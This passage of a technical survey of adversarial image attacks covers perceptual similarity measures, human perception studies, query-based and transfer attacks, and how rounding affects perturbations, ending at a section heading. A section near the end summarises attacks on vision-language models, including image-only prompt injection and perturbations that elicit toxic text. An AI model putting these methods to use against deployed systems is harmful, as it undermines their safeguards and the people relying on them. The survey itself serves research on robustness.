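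Asking people is slow, so the search had to work with few questions. It used at most 20 images at a time and needed about ten questions per participant to find an image that the model misclassified. It worked on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. Participants largely agreed about which images were closest, and their choices could differ from a ranking by L1 norm.

Salamati and colleagues also fooled networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks, using images that looked the same to participants as the originals. They conclude that defenders should train networks against changes that people consider small. As with the L1 attacks on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, the result does not necessarily contradict the robustness claimed for these networks, because a search guided by people is not restricted to changes within the L-infinity limit.

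### Why texture hides noise

The same noise is easier to see on a clear sky than on grass or fur. Vision responds mainly to differences in brightness between neighbouring areas, so a few more differences are hard to pick out where the picture already contains many. Psychologists call this masking. FGSM does not adjust for masking and changes the sky and the grass by the same amount.

In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) points out that norms treat all pixels alike, although people rely much more on some, such as those that form edges, than on others. He suggests testing models on sketches, where a small perturbation is easier to notice because no background texture hides it.

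An attacker can exploit masking by giving each coordinate its own limit, $|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon_i$, with small limits in smooth areas and larger ones in textured areas. The linear problem still separates into one problem per coordinate, so the best perturbation and its gain are

$$\delta_i = \varepsilon_i\,\text{sign}(g_i), \qquad g \cdot \delta = \sum_i \varepsilon_i |g_i|.$$

Suppose half of a photograph is sky and half is grass, and the gradient has the same average magnitude in both. A limit of 2/255 in the sky and 14/255 in the grass then gives the same gain as a limit of 8/255 everywhere. The largest change is almost twice as big, but the perturbation may well be less visible.

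*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) combines limits of this kind with attacks that change few pixels. It sets each pixel's limit according to how much the image varies around it horizontally or vertically, whichever is less. A pixel on a vertical edge differs strongly from its neighbours to the left and right but hardly at all from those above and below, so its limit is small. This keeps the attack away from clean straight edges, where stray pixels would be conspicuous.

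### Structural similarity

Image researchers have long had alternatives to pixel norms. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which they developed to assess the quality of compressed images, compares small windows of two images by their average brightness, their contrast and their local pattern. In its usual form, the score for a window is

$$\text{SSIM}(x, x') = \frac{2\mu\mu' + C_1}{\mu^2 + \mu'^2 + C_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{xx'} + C_2}{\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 + C_2},$$

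where $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the average pixel values in the two windows, $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ the standard deviations, and $\sigma_{xx'}$ the covariance. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and the score for an image is the average over its windows.

The second fraction makes the score sensitive to masking. Suppose an attacker adds noise of $\pm 8/255$ that averages to zero and is unrelated to the picture. The covariance equals the original variance, $\sigma^2$, and the noise adds $(8/255)^2 \approx 0.00098$ to the variance of the altered window. With the usual $C_2$ of 0.0009, a perfectly flat window scores 0.48, while a textured window with a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 0.96, even though the pixels change by the same amount in both.

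SSIM still did not fit the thresholds that Sen and colleagues measured. For the panda image, versions that people found just noticeably different from the original had clearly different SSIM scores depending on whether they were made with FGSM or by shifting the whole image towards grey. So SSIM reflects one important fact about vision that norms miss, but a given score does not correspond to a fixed level of visibility.

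### LPIPS

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares two images by the activations they produce inside a neural network trained for classification. An explanatory page, appliedAI's *perceptual metrics*, sets out the calculation. The network processes both images, and at several layers the method normalises the activations at each position to length 1. It then multiplies each channel (the output of one filter) by a weight, takes the distance between the two images' activations, averages over positions and adds up the layers:

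$$\text{LPIPS}(x, x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\| w_l \odot (\hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw} - \hat{y}'^{\,l}_{hw}) \right\|_2^2.$$

Here $\hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw}$ and $\hat{y}'^{\,l}_{hw}$ are the normalised activations of the two images at one position in layer $l$, which has $H_l \times W_l$ positions, and $\odot$ is channel-by-channel multiplication. The developers fitted the weights $w_l$ to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked more like an original. A score of 0 means the activations are identical, and higher scores mean the images are less similar.

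In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (August 2026), Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues reported LPIPS and SSIM for a many-step L-infinity attack, with a budget of 8/255, on four models that answer questions about pictures. The attack left each answer unchanged but lowered the model's confidence in correct answers and raised it in wrong ones. The table compares the perturbed images with two harmless changes.

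| Change to the image | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression at quality 95 | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Attack, 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Cropping by two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |

Measured by average LPIPS, the attack changes the images about as much as the crop does and 11 times as much as the light compression does. LPIPS varied widely between images, reaching as high as 0.385. Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe the perturbation as small but "not strictly imperceptible", because close inspection reveals it on a minority of images.

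Two changes with nearly the same LPIPS can look suspicious to very different degrees, so the comparison with the crop doesn't settle how visible the attack is. Cropping and resizing moves every edge slightly, which lowers SSIM sharply because the windows no longer line up. But it adds no noise, so a viewer without the original would have nothing to notice. The attack leaves the edges in place and adds speckle, which a viewer may spot on a plain wall even without the original.

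*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) gives a further reason for caution. It compares two versions of an attack at the same budget. The two versions had LPIPS scores of about 0.24 and 0.38, but both had SSIM scores of around 0.96. JPEG compression had lower LPIPS scores than the attacks, even though it introduced significant artefacts. LPIPS values also depend on the network used to compute them, so they are safest to compare within one paper.

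### Attacks on the perceptual measure itself

LPIPS depends on a neural network, which an attacker can also fool. The score has a gradient with respect to the image, so the attacker can use the methods of the earlier sections with LPIPS in place of the loss. The attacker can raise the score for two images that look alike or lower it for two that look different. *E-LPIPS* (Kettunen et al., 2019) demonstrated such attacks and proposed a more robust version that averages the score over many random transformations of the two images.

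Even an ordinary attack on a classifier can distort a distance based on network features. Sen and colleagues measured the L2 distance between the features that Inception v3 computed for the original and for the just-noticeable image. For the macaw, people found scattered red dots and a PGD perturbation equally hard to see, but the median distance was 1.8 for the dots and 13.6 for PGD. This difference is unsurprising because PGD had used that network's gradients. LPIPS differs from this distance in using several layers and weights fitted to human judgements, but it has the same potential weakness.

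*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) introduced attacks that solve the usual fixed-budget problem with a version of the LPIPS distance in place of the norm. The permitted images no longer form a cube or a sphere around the original, and the shape of the set changes from image to image. The set can include small shifts and colour changes that an L-infinity limit would forbid, as well as noise where the network's features hardly respond to it.

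Training against these attacks made networks more robust to several kinds of attack that were absent from training, including L-infinity and L2 perturbations, small spatial distortions and changes of colour. Training for a single norm, by contrast, often fails to protect against other norms. However, a limit based on LPIPS can allow a visible change that LPIPS underrates, or exclude a harmless change that it overrates, in which case the network is not trained against that change.

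LPIPS is more useful for comparing attacks after they have been generated, provided the attacker did not optimise against it. Shirian and Vadaei used it this way when they found that capping the largest change in L1 attacks reduced LPIPS.

### When the true label changes

A norm limit can also be too large. If it allows changes that make a picture show a different object, a model that keeps its original answer is wrong, but a robustness test would count it as correct. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies this failure.

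Researchers altered MNIST digits within the usual limits so that people would read them as different digits while the model's answer stayed the same. They found a similar-looking digit from another class and moved the original towards it as far as the limit allowed. With an L-infinity budget of 0.4, for example, an attacker can close the top of a 4 with a dark grey stroke, and some people will read it as a 9. When people were asked to label the altered images, they often chose the new digit.

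This is a serious problem for networks with proven robustness, because a proof that no perturbation within 0.4 can change the network's label also covers perturbations that should change it. Making such a network robust to larger perturbations can therefore increase its errors as judged by people. Warde-Farley and Goodfellow's argument that limiting the L-infinity norm preserves the true class holds only while the limit is small compared with the contrast that defines the class.

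For photographs, a budget of 8/255 lets the difference between two coordinates change by at most 16/255, or about 6% of the full range. This is too little contrast for an attacker to draw a new object, though they could blur the distinction between classes that already look alike. The standard MNIST budget of 0.3 allows a change of up to 60% of the range, so conclusions about digits do not transfer directly to photographs.

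### Perturbations that sway people

Tramèr and colleagues' perturbations changed people's answers by altering the digit's strokes. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) tested whether perturbations designed to fool neural networks could also influence people. They made perturbations that fooled several networks at once, showed people the images for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two classes. As a control, they turned some of the perturbations upside down before adding them, which kept the amount of noise the same but broke its relationship to the picture.

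The perturbations pushed people's answers towards the attacker's target. They were large enough to see, so the experiment did not test imperceptible changes. Elsayed and colleagues argue that adversarial examples don't have to be imperceptible, since requiring this would rule out adversarial examples for people by definition.

Borji finds the results intriguing but notes that the effects, though statistically significant, were small. He would like more controls to rule out explanations such as blur. He also finds the result less surprising when perturbations are allowed to be visible, because an attacker allowed to change a picture enough can make anyone see something else. Some later studies of how people interpret adversarial images disagree with one another.

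Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) addressed two of these limitations in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They let people look for as long as they liked and used much smaller perturbations. In one kind of trial, participants saw two altered copies of the same picture, one perturbed towards, say, "cat" and the other towards a different class, and chose the more cat-like copy. They chose the one perturbed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2/255.

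That is half the change at which the median participant noticed FGSM on the panda, so a perturbation may influence people's choices even when they cannot see what has changed. But the two tasks differ. A forced choice between two copies can reveal a very faint preference when averaged over many trials, and such a preference does not mean that anyone mistook the picture for a cat. Adversarial perturbations of the same size make an undefended network change its answer on many photographs.

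These results are evidence that networks and people use some of the same patterns. People's choices would not follow the direction of the perturbations if the perturbations were meaningless to human vision. Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features may therefore include some that people use weakly, without being aware of it.

### Do attacks need to be invisible?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) question the assumption behind all these measurements, that an attacker must start from a particular image and make changes no one can see. They looked for realistic situations where this is true and found hardly any convincing ones. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over. Someone who uploads a forbidden picture to a website can crop it, add a border or choose a different picture,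 as long as the content still serves its purpose.

They suggest describing what the attacker can do. Some attackers, such as someone sharing a pirated film, must preserve the content of an image. Others only have to avoid looking suspicious, and some can submit anything. Most of these attackers have more freedom than an L-infinity limit allows.

Borji similarly questions the usual reason for requiring an invisible change, that somebody would otherwise notice and report it, because nobody checks each image in a system that processes millions. He recommends measuring accuracy not just at one small budget but over a wide range of perturbation sizes, including visible ones, and comparing the resulting curve with the curve for people.

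Norm limits can be defended even if attackers don't obey them because, as Goodfellow describes it, they solve a labelling problem. To score a model on altered images, researchers need correct labels, and nobody has labelled those images. If the limit is small enough, they can reuse the original image's label. They can then generate any number of test cases, compare results exactly and sometimes prove that no permitted change will fool the model.

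This makes the L-infinity limit a minimal test. A model that changes its answer because of 8/255 of noise has failed on an image whose label is not in doubt. For this test, it matters much more that the label stays the same than that the noise is invisible, and it is usually safe to assume that a photograph keeps its label at 8/255. Gilmer and colleagues accept such limits for basic research but object when papers present them as models of a security threat.

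To test whether an attack can get past a human reviewer, a study would show participants altered and unaltered pictures without the originals and ask which ones looked tampered with, under the time pressure that reviewers face. The result would depend on the pictures, the screens and the reviewers' training as well as on the perturbation, so the same perturbation budget might go unnoticed in one setting and be detected in another.

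## Attacks on models whose gradients are hidden

FGSM needs the gradient of the loss, which an attacker can't compute without seeing the model's weights. The attacker can instead send the model many altered images and learn from its outputs (a query attack), or compute a perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the target (a transfer attack). Under an L-infinity limit, a query attack only has to find the right sign at each coordinate, and a transfer attack only needs the two models' gradients to agree in sign.

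### A plus or a minus for every coordinate

Some online services return a score for each class, which is enough to compute the loss. An attacker could then estimate the gradient by raising and lowering one coordinate at a time and recording how the loss changes. Inception v3 takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, so estimating a single gradient this way would require more than half a million queries.

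Under an L-infinity limit, the permitted perturbations form a cube, and a linear loss is largest at the corner whose signs match the gradient's. The attacker can therefore ignore the gradient's magnitudes and search only the corners, where every coordinate has moved by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. They can start with every coordinate at $-\varepsilon$, switch the coordinates to $+\varepsilon$ one at a time, and keep each switch that raises the loss. If the loss were exactly linear, one pass would find the best perturbation. Under an L2 limit, the attacker would also need the gradient's magnitudes.

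One pass still takes a query per coordinate. The advantage over estimating a gradient is that every query tests a full-size perturbation, so the search depends on the loss at the edge of the budget rather than the slope at the original image. In the earlier two-coordinate example, $J = x_1 + x_2 - 4x_1x_2$ with a budget of 0.5, FGSM gained nothing. A corner search starts at $(-0.5, -0.5)$, where $J = -2$. Switching the first coordinate raises $J$ to 1, and switching the second as well would lower it to 0, so the search keeps only the first switch and finds the maximum in three queries.

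### Combinatorial search

The $L_\infty$ ball around an image with $n$ coordinates has $2^n$ corners, too many to try. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) search them greedily. To check that corners are a reasonable place to look, they first ran PGD to convergence against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and found that most coordinates of the perturbation ended at $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$.

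The method keeps a set of coordinates at $+\varepsilon$ and adds or removes a coordinate when doing so raises the loss. Such searches come with guarantees if adding a coordinate helps less when the set is already larger. The loss does not always meet this condition. In a counterexample with two coordinates and a logistic loss, switching the second coordinate to $+\varepsilon$ raises the loss by 0.57 if the first is at $-\varepsilon$ and by 1.43 if the first is at $+\varepsilon$. The search still worked in practice, reaching slightly higher losses than PGD on 100 CIFAR-10 images.

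To save queries, the attack begins with large blocks and gives every coordinate within a block the same sign. On ImageNet, each initial block covers 32 × 32 pixels in one colour channel of a 256 × 256 grid, which leaves only 192 signs to choose. The attack then splits each block into four and continues, although it usually succeeds before reaching the finest blocks. It also records how much each block raised the loss when last measured, and it measures the blocks with the largest increases again first.

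Using one sign for a whole block can reduce the increase in loss. Under the linear approximation, the block contributes $\varepsilon\,|\sum_i g_i|$ to that increase, whereas separate signs would contribute $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. If the gradient's signs within a 32 × 32 block were unrelated, the block would achieve only about 1/32 of the possible increase. Since the attack does well with coarse blocks, networks are probably sensitive to coarse patterns as well as to fine noise.

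Moon and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) and at most 10,000 queries per image, counting only images that the network had classified correctly. The attack succeeded on 98.5% of them, with a mean of 722 queries and a median of 237. The best earlier method, Bandits, estimates the gradient. It succeeded on 94.9%, with a mean of 1,030 queries. PGD with full access to the network succeeded on 99.9%.

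Attacking without gradients was a greater disadvantage at smaller budgets. At 0.01, or about 2.6/255, the combinatorial search succeeded on 81.3% of images and PGD on 99.5%. Forcing a specific wrong label took more queries, a mean of 7,485 at the 0.05 budget, but the search succeeded on 99.9% of images within 100,000 queries. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255, the search succeeded on 48.0% of images and 20-step PGD on 47.2%, so hiding that network's gradients would have protected it very little.

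### The Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, replaced the systematic search with a random one. Their attack starts with vertical stripes one pixel wide and gives each stripe a random sign in each colour. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a square at a random position.
2. Choose $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random for each colour channel and apply it to the whole square.
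3. Query the model, and keep the change only if it reduces the true class's lead over the highest-scoring other class.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, from about 50 pixels wide to about 3 for a 224 × 224 image. The perturbation stays at a corner of the cube throughout, except where clipping keeps pixels in the valid range.

The table shows results on three normally trained ImageNet networks, with a limit of 10,000 queries. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

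| Network | Success, L-infinity 0.05 | Mean queries | Success, L2 5 | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 99.7% | 197 | 92.9% | 1,100 |
| ResNet-50 | 100.0% | 73 | 99.3% | 616 |
| VGG-16 | 100.0% | 31 | 99.2% | 377 |

On Inception v3, the L-infinity attack needed about a quarter as many queries as the combinatorial search. On VGG-16, the median number of queries was one, so the random stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images.

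The shape of the changes accounts for much of this efficiency. When Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced each square with the same number of randomly scattered pixels, with an independent sign for each value, the mean number of queries on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 401. They attribute the advantage of squares to the small filters in a network's first layer. A filter can respond most strongly when the perturbation covers its whole window, and for a given area a square contains the most windows. With 3 × 3 filters, for example, a 6 × 6 square contains 16 complete windows, while a 3 × 12 rectangle contains 10.

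Squares and stripes have sharp edges, which are easy to see. In Sen and colleagues' experiment, the median participant noticed a square on the panda photograph at less than half the change that a budget of 0.05 allows. An attack that uses these shapes to save queries may therefore be more visible than FGSM noise with the same L-infinity norm.

#### The version for L2

Under an L2 limit the coordinates share one budget, so changing one square takes budget from the rest of the image. The L2 version of the Square Attack picks two windows at random, resets one to the original image and uses the freed budget to strengthen the perturbation in the other. If the perturbations in the two windows have L2 norms of 3 and 4, the remaining perturbation can have a norm of 5, because $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$. The added pattern has two peaks of opposite sign and fades away from them, imitating the more localised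 perturbations that L2 attacks usually find.

The L2 attacks needed many more queries, but they also had a tighter budget, so the difference doesn't mean L2 is the harder norm to attack. Changing every coordinate of a 224 × 224 image by 0.05, as the L-infinity budget allows, gives an L2 norm of 19.4, almost four times the L2 budget of 5.

A corner search can also fail badly when used unchanged under an L2 limit. SignHunter, another sign-search attack, handles this limit by changing every coordinate by $\varepsilon/\sqrt{n}$, so it searches the corners of a cube that just fits inside the L2 ball. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues with an L2 budget of 2.5. The network's accuracy was 94.9% under SignHunter, compared with 36.0% under PGD with 100 restarts and 2.4% under one run of the Square Attack. With 784 pixels, SignHunter changes each by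 only 0.09, and this network's filters are insensitive to values below about 0.3.

Both the combinatorial search and the Square Attack need the model's scores. If a service returns only a label, the attacker can't tell from most queries whether the last change helped. Attacks for that setting exist, but Moon and colleagues note that they typically need up to a million queries per image.

### One step or many for transfer

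Transfer attacks require only a substitute model whose weaknesses resemble the target's, so they need no queries to the target. Goodfellow and colleagues expected this resemblance because they thought ordinary networks all behave like similar linear classifiers.

The linear approximation shows how much agreement a sign step needs. Let $g$ be the gradient on the substitute, $h$ the gradient on the target, and $a$ the share of $\|h\|_1$ on coordinates where the two have the same sign. If no entry of $g$ is zero, the step $\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g)$ raises the target's loss by

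$$\varepsilon \sum_i h_i\,\text{sign}(g_i) = \varepsilon\,(2a - 1)\,\|h\|_1.$$

With $a = 0.5$ the effects cancel. With $a = 0.55$ the attacker gains a tenth of what full access would give, so a budget of 16/255 has the same effect as 1.6/255 with full access. Even weak agreement is useful, but exploiting it takes a larger budget. This fits the common choice of 16/255 in transfer experiments.

Kurakin and colleagues tested transfer between ImageNet networks at that budget. They used one Inception v3 network to make adversarial examples from 1,000 images, then fed them to a second network of the same design that differed only in its random starting weights and the order of its training images.

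| Attack | Error rate on the first network | Successes that transferred | Error rate on the second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 52% |
| Basic iterative method | 78% | 46% | 51% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 100% | 13% | 32% |

The middle column counts only images that the first network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. By this measure, the attacks that were best at fooling the first network transferred worst. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that many-step attacks overfit to details of the first network's weights that the other network doesn't share. They conclude that one-step attacks are the best choice against a hidden model.

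The last column supports this less clearly. It counts every image, including those on which the attack failed to fool the first network, and there FGSM and the basic iterative method are almost equal. A network of this kind already misclassifies about 22% of the images without any attack. FGSM's higher transfer rate may partly be a selection effect, because it fools the first network on fewer images, and these are probably the easiest for any network to get wrong. The least-likely-class attack is clearly worse on both measures.

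### Momentum FGSM

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, wanted an attack that would fool its own network as reliably as the iterative method and transfer better than FGSM. Their method, momentum FGSM, adds up the gradients from successive steps and takes the sign of the running total:

$$v_{k+1} = \mu v_k + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_k, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_k, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k + \alpha\,\text{sign}(v_{k+1}).$$

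The total $v$ starts at zero, and the step size $\alpha$ is $\varepsilon$ divided by the number of steps. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm prevents one with unusually large entries from dominating the total. The factor $\mu$ sets how much of the previous total to keep at each step. Setting $\mu = 0$ gives the ordinary iterative attack. The attack transferred best with $\mu = 1$, which weights all past gradients equally.

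If a coordinate's gradient entries in three successive steps are 3, −1 and −1, the attack without momentum moves it up once and down twice. Momentum FGSM with $\mu = 1$ uses the sign of the running total, which is 3, then 2, then 1, so it moves the coordinate up every time even though the gradient changes sign.

The table gives success rates for examples made on Inception v3 with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps for the iterative attacks. All the networks had classified the 1,000 original images correctly.

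| Target | FGSM | Iterative | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (the source) | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

Momentum roughly doubled the iterative attack's success on other networks, but the adversarially trained one still resisted.

Using several source networks helped more. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three networks, attacked the average and tested the resulting images on a fourth. When the fourth was Inception v3, FGSM succeeded on 45.7% of images, the iterative attack on 72.1% and momentum FGSM on 87.9%. The iterative attack also beat FGSM when each of the other three networks was held out, so the advantage of a single step disappears when the attack has to fool several networks at once. We would expect this if iterative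 attacks transfer poorly because they overfit one network. With six source networks, momentum FGSM fooled held-out adversarially trained networks on 23% to 40% of images. The method won both attack contests at NIPS 2017.

#### Perturbation length as a rival explanation

Dong and colleagues mention that steadier steps may also improve transfer by producing a perturbation with a larger L2 norm. With ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$, a coordinate reaches the limit only if it moves the same way every time. If its direction were random at each step, its typical final change would be $\varepsilon/\sqrt{10}$, about a third of the limit. FGSM moves every coordinate the full distance. All three attacks have the same L-infinity budget, but the iterative one may use much less of it, which could also partly explain why it transfers less well than FGSM.

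Momentum also helped when the experiments were repeated with an L2 limit equal to the norm of a perturbation that changes every coordinate by 16/255. With six source networks, the L2 attack fooled the held-out adversarially trained networks on 56% to 67% of images, well above the rates under the L-infinity limit. But the L2 ball of this size contains the whole L-infinity cube, so the L2 attacker can use any perturbation the L-infinity limit allows and can also make larger changes to some pixels.

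### Does taking the sign hurt transfer?

If the substitute's loss is linear, taking a full-sized step in coordinates with negligible gradient entries can only increase that loss. But the signs of these entries may be little better than guesses for a different model, and several researchers argue that following them misdirects the attack.

Cheng and colleagues tested their replacement, a gradient step with the same L2 length as the sign step, with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. They also tried a version with an adjustable scale. These are success rates for examples made on Inception v3 and tested on Inception v4:

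| Attack | Sign step | Gradient step, same L2 length | Gradient step, tuned scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | 29.4% | 41.9% | 48.7% |
| Momentum | 55.1% | 56.2% | 59.0% |

Dropping the sign helped the plain iterative attack a great deal but hardly improved the one with momentum. On ResNet-152, the momentum attack did slightly worse with gradient steps of equal length (42.8%, compared with 43.0% with the sign). Cheng and colleagues explain that accumulated gradients become so large that the L-infinity limit clips most pixels, so the perturbation again consists mostly of $\pm\varepsilon$. On adversarially trained targets, however, gradient steps improved the momentum attack by an average of 4.2 points.

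These comparisons only partly control for L2 size. The first kind of gradient step has the same L2 length as the sign step before clipping, but the total perturbation can still differ in length, depending on how often steps cancel and how much the limit cuts off. In the tuned version, even the individual steps differ in length. Its best setting for ordinary networks moves more than half of the coordinates further than a sign step would. If the gradient's entries were normally distributed, the step would be about 1.7 times as long as a sign step before clipping. Some of the rise from 41.9% to 48.7% could therefore come from larger steps rather than a better direction.

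Han, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, chose a compromise between the sign and the gradient:

$$\text{rescale}(g) = c\;\text{sign}(g)\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log_2|g| - m}{s}\right),$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\log_2|g|$ over the coordinates, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which returns values between 0 and 1. With their usual setting, $c = 2$, each coordinate moves between 0 and 2 times as far as under the sign step. The compromise stays close to the sign. For a gradient of $(0.8, 10^{-8})$ the formula gives $(1.46, 0.54)$, so the second coordinate moves more than a third as far as the first although its entry is 80 million times smaller.

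In their headline result, the success rate of momentum attacks transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4 rises from 44.3% to 82.0%. Most of that gain probably comes from a second change, which averages the gradient over the current image and 12 randomly shifted versions of it. Without momentum, rescaling alone raised success from 21.7% to 31.4%, averaging alone raised it to 43.9%, and the two together raised it to 60.3%. Averaging also makes each step take 13 times as much computation. *Enhanced momentum* also collects gradients at additional points, which lie along the previous step's direction, and *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) reports that this improves transfer too.

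When Han and colleagues added rescaling to an attack that already used momentum and several image transformations, success on Inception v4 rose only from 83.3% to 86.2%. Larger values of $c$ raised it slightly further, to 87.2% at $c = 5$, but reduced success on one adversarially trained network from 67.5% to 54.7%. They suspect that larger steps cause more clipping. The L2 norm also differed here, since the average multiplier is roughly 1 at $c = 2$ and 2.5 at $c = 5$.

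The experiments are good evidence that taking the sign of the gradient is a poor choice for a plain iterative attack meant to transfer, at least at 16/255. They don't show that taking signs is harmful in general, because most of the benefit of avoiding them disappears once the attack averages gradients over time or over nearby images, which makes the signs more reliable. To separate the effect of a perturbation's direction from that of its size, researchers would have to compare finished perturbations with the same L-infinity and L2 norms.

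### Vision-language models

Recent transfer studies often attack vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary sentences. These answers have no single predicted label to change, so each study needs its own rule for success, and their success rates are hard to compare.

The L-infinity limit remains standard. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) uses PGD with a budget of 8/255 on a separate image encoder, by default a version of CLIP, which is trained to match pictures with captions. In the paper's tests on open models, an earlier attack called Attack-Bard succeeded 38.4% of the time. Half the budget of the older ImageNet experiments can therefore be enough for an attack to transfer fairly often, though people may still notice the change if they can compare the image with the original.

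A larger perturbation budget doesn't always make transfer attacks more successful. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026) measured how often attacked models produced toxic text. Transfer between two open models succeeded 55.0% of the time at 16/255 and 53.4% at 64/255, a difference within the reported variation.

Some attacks now vary the distortion limit across the image, as the texture-based attacks in the previous section do. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) divides the image into regions with different limits. In one setting, perturbations made on one open model succeeded every time on that model and 80% to 92% of the time on four others. Four of these five models reuse image-processing components from the fifth, BLIP-2, so this is an easier test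 than transfer to an unrelated system. The paper describes its perturbations as subtle noise and the least perceptible of those it compares, but this is based on example images, and people's thresholds for noticing the noise could differ.

The strongest claim about commercial models is in the title of a 2025 paper cited by *SGHA-Attack* (2026), which gives a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, three OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. If the claim is right, hiding these models' weights did not prevent attacks from transferring to them. How serious the weakness is depends on the perturbation budget and on what the paper counts as success, because making a model describe a picture slightly wrongly is much easier than making it give an answer the attacker chose.

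## Tests after saving, filtering, printing and photographing

In the experiments so far, the model usually received the exact pixel values that the attack computed. In practice an image must first be saved to a file, and sometimes it is also filtered, or printed and photographed. Each of these steps alters pixel values, and the attack succeeds only if enough of the perturbation remains. L-infinity attacks that use their whole budget generally survive saving and filtering better than minimum-norm attacks do, but the results from printing are mixed. An adversarial example's distance beyond the decision boundary can matter as much as the norm.

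### Rounding to 8-bit values

Saving an image as an 8-bit file rounds every coordinate to a whole level. If the original image came from such a file, a change of 8/255 is exactly eight levels and survives, a change of 0.4 levels disappears, and a change of 0.6 levels becomes one full level.

Rounding to 8 bits therefore removes nothing from an FGSM step whose budget is a whole number of levels. An L2 attack can spread its budget so thinly that rounding removes much of it. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack needed a mean norm of 0.96 to reach a random target on Inception v3, which is a root-mean-square change of only 0.47 levels over that network's 268,203 coordinates. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, rounded all their adversarial images to 8 bits. After rounding, the L2 attack had changed 32% of the pixels in an average ImageNet photograph, and FGSM had changed 99%.

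Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, ran 20 published attack tools with default settings and counted successes before and after rounding. Fourteen tools lost some of their successes, and eight lost more than half. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Attack | Images | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | MNIST | 98.61% | 98.58% |
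| Basic iterative method | ImageNet | 100% | 100% |
| Momentum FGSM | ImageNet | 100% | 100% |
| L-BFGS | ImageNet | 100% | 77% |
| NES-PGD | ImageNet | 100% | 53% |
| DeepFool | ImageNet | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | ImageNet | 100% | 10% |

The tools did not all attack the same network, so the before and after figures can be compared only within each tool. FGSM's tiny loss came from its default budget of 0.3, which is 76.5 levels, and it lost nothing with a budget of 76/255.

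The two largest losses in the table are for L2 attacks, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's, but the norm is not the only cause. L-BFGS, which also minimises the L2 norm, lost a smaller share of its successes than NES-PGD, an L-infinity attack that runs PGD with estimated gradients. Bu and colleagues then ran the basic iterative method in another software package, Foolbox, which by default searches between the original and the adversarial image for the decision boundary. With that search on, the method lost 90% of its successes, although the attack and the norm had not changed. The search leaves the image so close to the boundary that a rounding error of half a level can restore the correct label. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) gives the same explanation for the failures of low-distortion attacks, and reports that rounding makes almost no difference when perturbations are large.

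An attacker can undo most of the damage from rounding with the pixel-by-pixel search that Carlini and Wagner run afterwards. Their published success rates count only rounded images, whereas the 10% in the table comes from their tool at its default settings. Bu and colleagues obtained a version that includes the search from Carlini. On MNIST, far more of its images still fooled the classifier after rounding, and the perturbations were no larger. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down. For example, a change of 2.4 levels becomes 3 instead of 2 if the larger change helps the attack, so to first order, rounding can't weaken the attack.

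### Feature squeezing

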